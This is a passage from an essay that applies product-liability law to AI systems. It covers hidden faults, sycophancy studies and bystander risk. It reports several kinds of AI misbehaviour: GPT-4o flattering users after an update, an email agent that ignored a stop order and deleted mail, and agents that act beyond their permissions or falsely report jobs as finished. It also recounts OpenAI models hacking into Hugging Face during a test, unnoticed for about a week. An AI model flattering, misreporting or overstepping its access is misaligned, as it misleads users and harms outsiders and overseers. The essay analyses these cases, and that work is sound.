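Technology companies object to this kind of liability. In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois HB5044, the Chatbot Liability Act* (2026), the trade association NetChoice argues against a similar bill on the grounds that AI systems aren't products in the relevant sense and that fraud and negligence law already deals with bad actors. A rule with no defect test might also lead a company to withdraw a chatbot that prevents many injuries and causes a few, because the company would owe compensation for the injuries it caused and get no credit for those it prevented. But such a rule also gives the company a reason to look for safeguards that no claimant would have known to propose.

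Neither bill is law. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists the AI LEAD Act's last action as its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed the bill as introduced. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. The New Jersey bill dates from 5 October 2026. An Assembly committee approved it on 19 October, five to one with one abstention, and Giella reports that it was before the Appropriations Committee in mid-November. It still needs the approval of the full Assembly, the state Senate and the governor.

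Members of Congress have since proposed other liability rules. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan has a plan to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have also been drafting a bill that includes a duty of care for AI companies and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If it passed in that form, it could displace a New Jersey statute, whereas the AI LEAD Act would let states keep their own stronger protections.

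## Faults that users cannot see

Huntington Coach knew that its buses had no backup alarm, and Jimmy Linegar's police force could see where its vests left an officer uncovered. Their choices provided some evidence because the missing protection was obvious. Many faults are hidden, and for about 25 years New York's courts made a manufacturer's liability depend on whether a fault was hidden or obvious.

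### Obvious dangers and hidden ones

In November 1945 Antonio Campo was helping with the onion harvest on his son's farm. As he emptied a crate into a machine that cut the tops off the onions, its steel rollers caught his hands, and he lost both. The rollers had no guard. To stop them, someone had to shift a gear on the tractor, about fifteen feet from where the operator stood.

Campo sued the makers for leaving out a guard and a stopping device. Fuld (1950), writing for New York's highest court in *Campo v. Scofield*, rejected the claim. A maker owed users a product free from "latent defects and concealed dangers", and nothing about these rollers was concealed. An axe maker doesn't have to compensate people who cut themselves, and Fuld saw no reason to treat an onion machine differently. He thought the legislature should decide whether manufacturers owed more than this.

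Fuchsberg (1975) dissented in *Meyer v. Gehl Co* when the court applied the rule to an injured six-year-old, who may not see what is obvious to an adult. The court abandoned the rule a year later.

In that case, Paul Micallef operated a printing press 150 feet long. When a speck of dirt got onto the printing plate, he tried to remove it by holding a piece of plastic against the spinning cylinder. The press drew in the plastic and his hand. He tried to reach a shut-off button but couldn't. Micallef knew the danger, and his foreman had just told him to be careful, but printers usually did this job with the press running because restarting it took at least three hours. An engineer testified that at least three kinds of guard were available, two of them for more than 30 years, and that none would have interfered with the work.

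Cooke (1976), in *Micallef v. Miehle Co*, held that a maker must take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks, whether obvious or hidden. A jury can still consider how obvious the danger was when deciding whether the injured person was careful enough. Cooke was persuaded by several criticisms of the old rule, including that it encouraged bad design "in its obvious form", since a maker was safer from lawsuits if the danger was visible.

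*Campo* and *Micallef* disagree about who should pay, but the distinction between obvious and hidden dangers is still useful as a point about evidence. If farmers can see the rollers and still buy the machine, most of them presumably think they can keep their hands out, or that the saved labour is worth the risk. They may be wrong, and the buyer may not be the person feeding in the onions, but their purchases reflect some judgement about the rollers. Now suppose the machine also has a cracked bearing inside a sealed housing. Farmers buy it as readily as a sound one, so the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio are equal and the ratio is 1, however many machines are sold.

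In practice a few people usually learn something about a hidden fault, from a repairman or a news story, so the ratio may be slightly above 1. The ratio depends on what the people who accepted the product had noticed, whereas under *Campo* a court could call a danger obvious even if the injured person had never noticed it. This was another of the complaints that Cooke reviewed.

Each machine also had a control problem, because the man couldn't stop it from where he was standing when he needed to. Anyone beside the onion machine could have measured the fifteen feet. Summer Yue's email agent had much the same fault, but she couldn't see it, because her phone let her type an order to stop and gave no sign that the order wouldn't work.

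### Defective without proof of a fault

Around 2000, surgeons in Germany gave two patients pacemakers made by the American company Guidant. A seal in these pacemakers could slowly degrade. *Pacemakers by Guidant Have Flaw* (Meier, 2005) reports that moisture could then build up inside and make the pacemaker fail, and that 28,000 of the affected pacemakers were still in patients when the company alerted doctors in July 2005. The notice from Guidant (2005) adds that nobody had sold or implanted these models for four years. Buyers had therefore made all their choices before the warning came and could not punish the company by choosing a different pacemaker.

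The two patients had their pacemakers replaced, and their insurer wanted the importer, which later became part of Boston Scientific, to pay. Courthouse News reports that nobody tested the old pacemakers before they were thrown away. The company argued that these two might have worked properly. The insurer cited expert evidence that the model was between 17 and 20 times as likely as normal to fail early. EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH* explains that the European Union's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may treat every one of them as defective without proof about the individual unit. The cost of replacement surgery also counts as damage.

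A patient's own experience could hardly have revealed the problem. Suppose that one normal pacemaker in 1,000 fails early (the real rate may be different). The suspect model fails at 20 times that rate, or one in 50. The probability that a patient has no trouble is then 0.999 with a normal pacemaker and 0.98 with the suspect model, so one contented patient favors the hypothesis that the pacemaker is normal by a likelihood ratio of about 1.02.

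The court's approach fits AI models well in one respect, because copies of a model share their faults, whereas only some of Guidant's seals would ever degrade. If a tester finds that one copy ignores a stop command under certain conditions, the owner of another copy can't reasonably reply that hers has never done so, since she may not have used it under those conditions.

The ruling has limits, though. The court stressed what these devices do and how vulnerable their users are, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft points out. The cases concerned pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The defibrillators had a magnetic switch that could stick, which might have stopped them from working in a cardiac emergency (RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, describes this case). A judge might well decline to treat every email agent as defective because of a raised risk of lost mail. *Is There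 a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test?* (Bergkamp, 2017) questions the test even for medical devices. But a raised failure rate is good evidence about control in any product, however the law treats it.

### When the maker could not have known either

A manufacturer may answer that it, like its customers, couldn't have seen the fault. European law has allowed this defence since 1985, but it failed in *A v National Blood Authority*, where doctors already knew of the risk.

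The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) keeps the defence, but the maker has to prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The word "objective" makes this demanding, because a company that never ran the obvious test can't rely on its own ignorance. Showing that a million customers had noticed nothing wouldn't help much either. Customers don't run laboratory tests, so a competent tester might quickly find a fault that they all missed.

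For software, the relevant period can also be long. The directive refers to knowledge at the time of release or while the product was within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can supply updates has that control. Suppose a company releases a chatbot in January with a fault that no known method could detect. In June researchers publish a method that detects it, and in December the chatbot injures someone. If the company could have updated the chatbot all along, it will probably struggle to defend itself on the ground that the fault was undetectable in January.

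A separate rule normally protects a maker if the defect arose only after the product went on sale. The directive removes that protection when the defect comes from software, or from the lack of a safety update, that is within the maker's control. Member countries may also abolish the undiscoverable-defect defence, but new laws that do so must cover specific categories of product and serve the public interest. (A correction published in May 2026 slightly changed the starting date, so the directive now applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026.)

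A company that wins on this defence has persuaded a court that its product had a defect nobody could have known about. Its customers may have been happy with the product throughout.

### A ChatGPT update that users liked

Patients would object to a failing pacemaker if they knew about it, but some faults in AI systems please the people they affect. The best-known of these faults is sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users, which the people suing OpenAI complain about.

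On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The updated model turned out to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the company came to release it with these faults.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, so the exact causes are uncertain.

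Before release, OpenAI ran its standard tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing how they rated and used it with how other users rated and used the old version. The group with the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend a long time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release. It gave more weight to the good results than to the testers' vague unease and released the update, which it has since called "the wrong call".

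User approval was part of what the training aimed at here, and then part of the evidence that the training had gone well. Similarly, if a teacher gives a class the exam questions in advance, high marks don't show much about what the class knows. A company that trains a model to win thumbs-up should expect more of them, whether the model has become more useful or only more agreeable.

Users do sometimes notice these faults. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company lists user feedback among the signals it watched over the two days after the release. By that Sunday it knew something was wrong. Complaints can reveal a fault even when average ratings don't, but someone has to read them and take them seriously despite the average.

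The episode provides some evidence about control, mostly from the withdrawal of the update. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and began returning everyone to the earlier version on Monday, which took around 24 hours. This is decent evidence that the company could replace a faulty version within days. It had less control over what its training produced, because it had tried to make the model's personality more intuitive and instead made the model sycophantic. OpenAI could not have learned either point from the favourable A/B test.

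### Experiments with flattering advice

A single update can't establish whether people generally prefer a flattering system. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, starting with how common flattery was. They gave 11 leading models thousands of requests for personal advice, including 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of those cases.

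The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply from an AI model that either said they were in the right or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the second, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot instructed either to approve or to disapprove of the user's behaviour. Afterwards everyone answered the same questions, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7.

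| Effect of the approving AI, compared with the disapproving one | Imagined quarrel | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make things better | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the responses | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the AI again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

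People rated the approving system higher and were more willing to use it again, although it had made them less inclined to reconcile with others. They also seemed unaware that it was flattering them, since they used words like "objective" and "fair" for it about as often as for the disapproving system.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, adds an experiment with 801 more people. Half of them believed the reply came from a human. That belief made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, so a "written by AI" label probably won't protect people from flattery.

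The 13% figure needs careful interpretation. In the live experiment, the instructions told the less popular chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would enjoy eight rounds of that treatment, so an even-handed chatbot that sometimes agreed and sometimes didn't might have scored as well as the flattering one, or better. The participants also reported what they expected to do after one conversation, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they did over the following months. Since they discussed real conflicts from their own lives, nobody can say how many of them were in the right.

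We can learn little from these experiments about whether anyone can control a chatbot. If anything, the researchers controlled theirs very well. They told one version to approve and the other to disapprove, and both did. A company could build a chatbot that flatters its users excessively and still obeys every instruction the company gives it.

If a user asks a sycophantic system for an honest opinion and mistakes its praise for honesty, she won't correct the system. People need to see what a system is doing to control it, and sycophancy interferes with that. Similarly, if an office thermometer always showed the temperature people hoped for, they would leave the heating alone and tell anyone who asked that the thermometer worked very well.

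### How users rated the conversations that could harm them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how people talk to a chatbot of their own accord, unlike laboratory participants, who are paid to do so. Researchers from Anthropic and two outside institutions used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025, without reading them individually.

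The study looked for conversations that could leave people *disempowered*, meaning that their beliefs are false, or that their value judgements or actions don't reflect their own values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality if Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot, and severe potential to distort the user's actions if they hand over decisions across many parts of life.

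Such conversations were rare. The most common severe kind, severe potential to distort reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality.

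Some users noticed the damage after sending messages that Claude had written for them, and came back to say they regretted it, with words like "it wasn't me". The study found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. The real figure is probably higher, because many people who regret taking advice don't return to the adviser to say so.

The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. This would make sense if people rate a response before they act on it. A man who asks for a message to send to his girlfriend might be pleased with it when he reads it, and any regret would come after he sends it.

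Other explanations are possible. People who rate conversations are volunteers and may not resemble other users. The subject may also matter, since someone who gets help with a painful break-up may be more grateful than someone who gets help with a spreadsheet, even if Claude advises both equally well. Sharma and colleagues themselves suggest that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else. Still, they found something similar without live users. A preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and can supply the reward in training, sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher, even though its makers had trained it to favour honest and harmless answers.

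The study did not test whether Anthropic could correct or stop Claude, so neither the low rates nor the high ratings are evidence about that. It does raise a question about whether users are in control. Someone who returns every few minutes for the next line to send can stop whenever he likes, and Claude does exactly what he asks. But if he no longer decides what he wants to say, it's hard to see how he is still setting the goals.

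### When approval counts against a system

If users cannot see a fault and neither like nor dislike its effects, their approval is not evidence of whether the system has it. If they like the effects, their approval can be evidence that the system has the fault.

This example uses invented numbers to work through the April 2025 update. Suppose that an update is equally likely to make a model more useful, more flattering, or neither. Either change gives the update an 80% chance of clearly better ratings in an A/B test, compared with 10% if it makes neither change. Suppose also that expert testers say the model feels off in 60% of cases if it has become more flattering, and in 10% of cases otherwise.

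| What the update did | Before any test | After better ratings | After the testers' remark as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the model more useful | 33% | 47% | 14% |
| Made it more flattering | 33% | 47% | 84% |
| Neither | 33% | 6% | 2% |

The better ratings raise the probability that the update made the model more useful, which is why companies run these tests. They raise the probability that it made the model more flattering by the same amount, from 33% to 47%, so the users' approval is also evidence of this fault. The ratings can't distinguish between the two explanations, however many users take part. The testers' remark raises the probability of flattery further, from 47% to 84%, because they would be much more likely to make it about a model that had become more flattering. A vague comment from a few people may therefore be more informative than a precise average from thousands,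 provided that the smaller group is looking for something the larger one isn't.

How far this applies to control depends on whether users like the particular lack of control. Most people would hate an agent that loses their mail. But they may prefer one that doesn't ask before each deletion, as in the earlier example, or enjoy one that reports every job as finished. If so, high ratings are a reason to check whether the agent asks before it acts and whether the jobs it reports as finished are done.

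### Who can see such faults

In *Micallef*, Cooke quoted an earlier judgment's observation that products had become so complicated that often only the manufacturer could know whether one was safe. That is partly true of AI. Sharma and colleagues could study 1.5 million private conversations because two of the four authors work for Anthropic, which holds them. But an outsider who knows what to test for can also find a good deal. Cheng and colleagues, who are at two universities, found widespread flattery in 11 models using little more than access to the models and a collection of old Reddit posts.

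Courts can obtain some of the rest. Under the European Union's directive, an injured person with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. But this disclosure comes after an injury, sometimes years after people began using the product.

A developer can look for these faults before release. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. Suppose a developer finds in its own tests that a new model deceives people more than its predecessor and often acts beyond its permissions.

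Going beyond those tasks would be a fairly direct failure of control, and the developer would know about it before the public had used the model. There would be no user feedback to consult, so outsiders would have to rely on the developer's account of its test results. If the developer gave up a planned release because of those results, its account would be fairly credible, since it would have little reason to invent a result that made it cancel a release. If the same tests had cleared the model, outsiders would have more reason to ask for the details.

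## Risks to people who never chose the system

Users who dislike a system can stop using it, but people who never chose it don't have that option, and the harm it does to them may never affect its sales or ratings. Courts, which call such people bystanders, had to decide first whether a bystander can bring a claim against a manufacturer, and then whose view of the product should count.

### How courts came to protect bystanders

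In March 1962 Sandra Elmore and her husband bought a new Rambler station wagon in California. She noticed that it shimmied at 60 to 65 miles an hour. Her husband could barely feel it and didn't think she should miss work to have it checked. In April, when the car had under 2,800 miles on it, a driver behind her saw strong sparks beneath it, as if a big piece of metal had hit the road. The Rambler swerved onto the wrong side and struck Anna May Waters's car. An engineer who examined the wreck thought the drive shaft had come loose before the crash, because of bad fastenings or metal failure.

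The trial judge dismissed both women's claims before the defence had presented its case. The California Supreme Court reversed this in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969), and let Waters claim against the maker and the dealer without proving that either had been careless. A few years earlier, the second Restatement had taken no position on whether bystanders could bring such claims. The court reasoned that buyers can at least inspect a car and stick to reputable makers and dealers, while other motorists ordinarily can't. It said that, if anything, bystanders "should be entitled to greater protection than the consumer or user" if the maker could have foreseen the injury.

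Nobody established whether the shimmy was related to the drive shaft. Still, the Elmores had a possible warning and a chance to act on it, and Waters had neither. The Elmores' decision to keep driving was weak evidence that the car seemed sound to them, but we can't infer anything about the Rambler from Waters's presence on the same road.

Forty years later a federal appeals court faced the same question in a Pennsylvania case. In May 2003 Melvin Shoff was cutting his grass on a Simplicity riding mower when his granddaughter, Ashley Berrier, tried to hand him a flower. He stopped the blades and told her to go inside. Thinking she had gone, he restarted the blades, reversed, and ran over her leg. Surgeons had to amputate her left foot.

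Simplicity's riding mower had nothing to stop the blades in reverse, although the company had patented two such mechanisms in 1976. The Third Circuit's *Berrier v. Simplicity Manufacturing, Inc* (2009) recounts that riding mowers backed over people more than 100 times a year, about once for every 5,000 to 6,000 mowers sold. Nearly all the victims were under five, and nearly all died or lost a limb. Between 1982 and 1992, other makers sold almost two million mowers with a blade-stopping device. The trial judge pointed to four accidents involving such mowers, but in each the operator had disabled the device.

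A study from the 1980s found that at least 40% of operators had switched the feature off. The device repeatedly interrupts their work, while the accident it prevents is rare and usually happens to somebody else. Indifference can't be the whole explanation, since Shoff would presumably have put up with a lot of inconvenience to save his granddaughter's foot. But with odds of one in several thousand, few operators expect to need the device.

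The Third Circuit let Ashley's claims go forward because it predicted that Pennsylvania's highest court would adopt the third Restatement's rule, which covers anyone a defective product harms. Pennsylvania's court later declined to adopt that Restatement wholesale, as the American Law Institute's *PA Continues to Follow 2nd Restatement of Torts* reports. Alabama's highest court has extended its version of strict liability to bystanders only through a narrow exception for rescuers, according to Taylor Anderson's law firm note *Do innocent bystanders have standing to assert product liability claims*.

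### Judging a bystander's danger from the buyer's side

The right to sue helps a bystander much less if the test for a defect still depends on what buyers know. In 1984, Myron Batts was working in an often noisy room at a Mississippi plant when a colleague reversed a forklift into him without sounding the horn. The forklift dated from 1965, when reversing alarms were optional. Batts sued the maker, arguing that it should have fitted an alarm, warning lights or mirrors.

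In *Batts v. Tow-Motor Forklift Company* (1992), the trial judge had told the jurors that an open and obvious danger could not make the forklift unreasonably dangerous. Two of the three Fifth Circuit judges held that this instruction was correct even when the injured person was a bystander, because they understood Mississippi to use the consumer expectations test. Under that test, if an ordinary consumer would see the danger, it did not matter whether Batts, the bystander, had seen it.

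Judge Bright dissented, arguing that buyers and drivers know a forklift may reverse without warning, but that the danger is obvious to someone on foot only if they see the machine coming. He also shared the worry in *Micallef* that protecting makers from claims over obvious dangers encourages bad design.

Batts received workers' compensation, so he lacked a remedy only against the forklift's maker. The jury found that the forklift wasn't defective and never reached the separate question of whether a defect was obvious. But the disputed instruction had helped to define a defect, so it may have influenced that finding.

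In 1993 the Mississippi Supreme Court announced that the state had used the risk-utility test since 1988, and that an obvious danger didn't automatically defeat a claim. A judge then reopened Batts's case, but the Fifth Circuit closed it again in *Batts v. Tow-Motor Forklift Company* (1995), because a later change in the law wasn't enough to undo a final judgment.

Witnesses at the trial disagreed about whether the forklift had a working bell that day. The mechanic who maintained the forklifts said he replaced the bells once or twice a year because they got knocked off or the operators tampered with them. The employer had bought the forklift and the operators drove it every day, but their continued use of it could not show that it was safe to walk behind.

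The same problem could arise with an AI agent that writes to people on its owner's behalf. Suppose every owner knows that the agent sometimes makes false accusations, and it accuses a stranger of fraud. On the majority's reasoning in *Batts*, the owners' knowledge would count against her, even though she had never heard of the agent.

### Why informed buyers may choose too little safety for others

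Geistfeld (2009), in *The Value of Consumer Choice in Products Liability*, starts from an old legal maxim that people are not wronged by what they consent to. Geistfeld argues that product liability law, properly understood, respects buyers' choices, and that the value of those choices explains some of the limits on makers' liability. For example, a motorcyclist who understands the risk and buys a bike without leg guards has a weak complaint if he suffers a leg injury that guards would have prevented.

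An informed buyer's consent covers only the risks to himself. He can't consent on behalf of a pedestrian he might hit, so the argument for respecting his choice doesn't apply when someone else bears the risk.

Buyers who protect themselves sometimes protect other people too. A loose drive shaft endangers both the driver and oncoming traffic, so a driver who has it fixed for her own sake makes both safer. With a reversing alarm, the buyer pays but other people get most of the benefit. The buyer of a very heavy car may even gain safety at other people's expense, because the weight that protects her in a collision makes her car more dangerous to people in the other car. In these last two cases, a buyer can understand the risks perfectly and still choose less safety for others than those people would choose for themselves.

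In the earlier worked example, the AI agent's confirm-and-undo step would prevent $3.5 million of harm a year at a cost of $2.5 million. Suppose that 80% of that harm falls on people who don't use the agent, who might be suppliers whose payments go astray or strangers whose records the agent deletes. Users then gain only $0.7 million from a step that costs them $2.5 million, so they are $1.8 million better off without it. Without the step, outsiders suffer $2.8 million more harm, so society as a whole loses $1 million a year when users get what they prefer.

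Write *D* for the harm that the step prevents, *B* for its cost to users, and *s* for the share of the harm that falls on outsiders. Users who consider only their own interests want the step when

$$B < (1-s)\,D$$

whereas it is worth having for society whenever *B* is less than *D*. The table applies this to different values of *s*, all of them invented.

| Share of harm borne by outsiders | Users' gain from the step | Users' gain minus its cost | Society's gain minus its cost |
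|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3.5 million | +$1.0 million | +$1.0 million |
| 20% | $2.8 million | +$0.3 million | +$1.0 million |
| 50% | $1.75 million | −$0.75 million | +$1.0 million |
| 80% | $0.7 million | −$1.8 million | +$1.0 million |

Users stop wanting an agent to ask before it acts once outsiders bear more than about 29% of the harm. Above that level, well-informed users will favour an agent that doesn't ask, so if two agents look alike from outside and one is far more popular, its popularity is a reason to suspect that it lacks this safeguard.

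The outsiders could in principle pay users to accept the step, since the outsiders would gain $2.8 million and the users need only $1.8 million. But the outsiders are scattered, and most don't know they will be harmed.

Liability can lead users to take account of harm to outsiders that they would otherwise ignore, if the developer must compensate outsiders in full and passes the cost on through its prices. Without the safety step, users pay an extra $4 million to cover outsiders' losses and suffer $1 million of harm themselves, for a total of $5 million. With the step, those figures fall to $1.2 million and $0.3 million, and the step itself costs $2.5 million, for a total of $4 million. Users therefore prefer the safer agent. But this works only for harm that outsiders discover, trace to the agent and can afford to sue over.

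Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, proposes judging an AI system's guardrails by whether they perform more dangerously than consumers expect. Consumers who have been adequately warned don't expect a guardrail to remove every risk, so a developer wouldn't be liable merely because its system caused harm. That seems fair between a developer and its customers, and it avoids punishing companies for adding safeguards that sometimes fail. The test is harder to apply to outsiders, who received no warning and couldn't have turned the product down even if they had.

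### The Tesla crash in Key Largo

An American jury has considered a case in which a stranger died in a crash involving a partly automated car that someone else had chosen. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. The car had Autopilot, which helps with driving but requires the driver to pay attention. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

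McGee settled with the couple's side. Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo then took Tesla to trial in a federal court in Miami. They argued that the design was defective because it lacked three things:

- geofencing, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road;
- a camera-based monitor, which would have made sure that he was watching the road;
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's own lane.

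The plaintiffs also said that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Their lawyers criticised the name "Autopilot" for overstating what the car could do, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*.

In August 2025, the first federal jury to decide a case about a fatal Autopilot accident found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

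It mattered a good deal that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. If McGee, the driver, had sued, most states' rules would have given him nothing because more than half of the fault was his, even though a bystander could have received millions for the same crash.

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that the car was not defective, that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, and that it had given extensive warnings. It also said the jury should not have heard about statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, or about other accidents that it considered too different from this one. Judge Beth Bloom refused in a decision made public in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance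 Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in July 2026.

### The case against requiring more safeguards

That month three trade groups joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) in support of Tesla. The brief argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It says that the three features weren't standard in the industry, that ordinary consumers wouldn't have expected them, and that no one would have expected the car to take back control from a driver who was overriding its assistance by pressing the accelerator.

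The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also points out that the features have drawbacks. A car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may run into it. The people in the second car are third parties too, so this is a real objection, and answering it would require crash data.

The brief's main concern is incentives. The plaintiffs argued that a car with Autopilot needs these features, not that every car does, so Tesla might have faced less liability if it had offered no driver assistance. The brief calls this an "innovation tax". If driver assistance prevents more crashes than it causes, a rule that discourages it could also increase bystander deaths.

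But it's sensible to ask more of a car with Autopilot. A driver who has to steer every second soon learns that he can't look for his phone, whereas a system that steers for him may make it easier to look away. Even according to the brief, almost any safety feature may embolden some reckless users. If Autopilot adds to a risk, it's reasonable to ask whether it should come with something to reduce that risk. Industry custom can't settle that question, for the reasons Hand gave in the tugboat case.

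The argument about expectations is even weaker here because Benavides Leon was not Tesla's customer. Buyers may well have disliked the idea of a camera watching them or limits on where they could use Autopilot. Their preferences are relevant to the drawbacks of these features, but they can't show that she accepted the risk of standing near a car without those features.

The verdict is only modest evidence about control. If the brief is right that McGee was overriding the system, the car was responding to his foot on the pedal. But control also requires someone to see what is happening, and a driver who is searching the floor can't. The proposed monitor would have checked whether the driver was watching. Autopilot's popularity couldn't have shown whether the car remained under control when drivers stopped paying attention, because satisfied owners may have stayed attentive or happened to look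 away when nobody was in front of the car.

### An AI agent that reached another company

An AI agent can affect people and companies with no connection to its user, whereas the victim of a car accident is at least on the same road. This may happen before the public has any chance to accept the agent.

In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, described a test in which OpenAI's models accessed Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work. OpenAI had given the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, a benchmark of their maximum hacking ability. According to people familiar with the investigation, the break-in lasted days, and OpenAI noticed it only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted (iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* puts the delay at about a week).

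Public acceptance is almost no evidence of controllability here. The internal prototype had no satisfied customers whose experience could count, because the public had not chosen it. Anyone who found GPT-5.6 Sol useful for ordinary work had learned nothing about how it would behave in a hacking test. The delay, if the account of it is correct, is much better evidence about controllability, because OpenAI had set the goal but for about a week didn't see what its agent was doing and so couldn't correct it.

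Late discovery also matters because outsiders depend on other people to tell them what happened. Summer Yue could watch on her phone as OpenClaw deleted her email, but someone whose data an unknown agent has copied may not notice. Even if they do, they may not know that an AI system was responsible or whose it was.

This can distort a developer's records. The agent from the worked example causes 100 harmful incidents a year, 80 of them to outsiders. If users report nine in ten of the incidents that affect them, but outsiders trace and report only one in ten of theirs, the developer hears of 18 incidents from users and 8 from outsiders. It would then record 26 incidents instead of 100, and users would appear to suffer most of the harm when they actually suffer a fifth of it.

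The law on bystanders may not fit such cases well. In *Quinn v. GE* (2026), before the Supreme Court of Maryland, General Electric proposed defining a bystander as "someone present when and where the products at issue were used". That definition covers Batts and Ashley Berrier, but it would be hard to apply to a company whose systems an agent enters over the internet.

### Whether politics can supply the missing consent

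Defenders of a risky technology can reply that the public accepts such risks collectively, through elections and regulation. Pedestrians do not agree to each passing car, but elected governments license drivers and set vehicle safety standards, and people who dislike the rules can vote for someone who promises to change them. If everyone exposed to a risk could veto it, there would be no roads. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce takes the related view that product design should be left to engineers and safety regulators.

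A regulator can consider both drivers and pedestrians, which a car buyer has little reason to do. It can also look at thousands of accidents, while a jury sees one. If a legislature has openly debated a risk and decided who should bear it, the decision has some authority even over people who voted against it.

However, the history of riding mowers shows that the absence of a rule doesn't always mean the regulator saw no danger. In 1974 a study for the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator, recommended that the blades stop automatically in reverse. The commission proposed a rule in 1977 but withdrew that part of it in 1984, after requests from the industry's trade association. It thought a voluntary standard would be a more efficient use of its resources, though it still believed that mowers with the feature should be safer. Later discussions raised doubts about how quickly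 the blades would need to stop and whether consumers would accept a mower that didn't cut in reverse. The industry's standard required the feature, with an override, in 2003, and the manufacturer Simplicity began fitting it in September 2004.

At the rate of more than 100 accidents a year, there would have been over 2,600 between the proposed rule and the industry standard. A rule wouldn't have prevented all of them, since old mowers stay in use and some owners disable the device. But most people had probably never heard of the proposal, and the children were too young to vote, so it would be strange to say that the public had accepted these injuries. The doubt about whether consumers would accept the feature shows how buyers' preferences can influence a regulator, even when others face most of the danger.

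Elections are an imprecise way to consent to a particular product. Voters choose between candidates who differ on taxes, schools and many other issues, so we can infer very little from the result about what they think of AI agents. Some of the people at risk live in other countries and, like the future residents of Taebi's town with the nuclear waste, have no vote. A government also can't have accepted a risk that the developer itself hasn't noticed.

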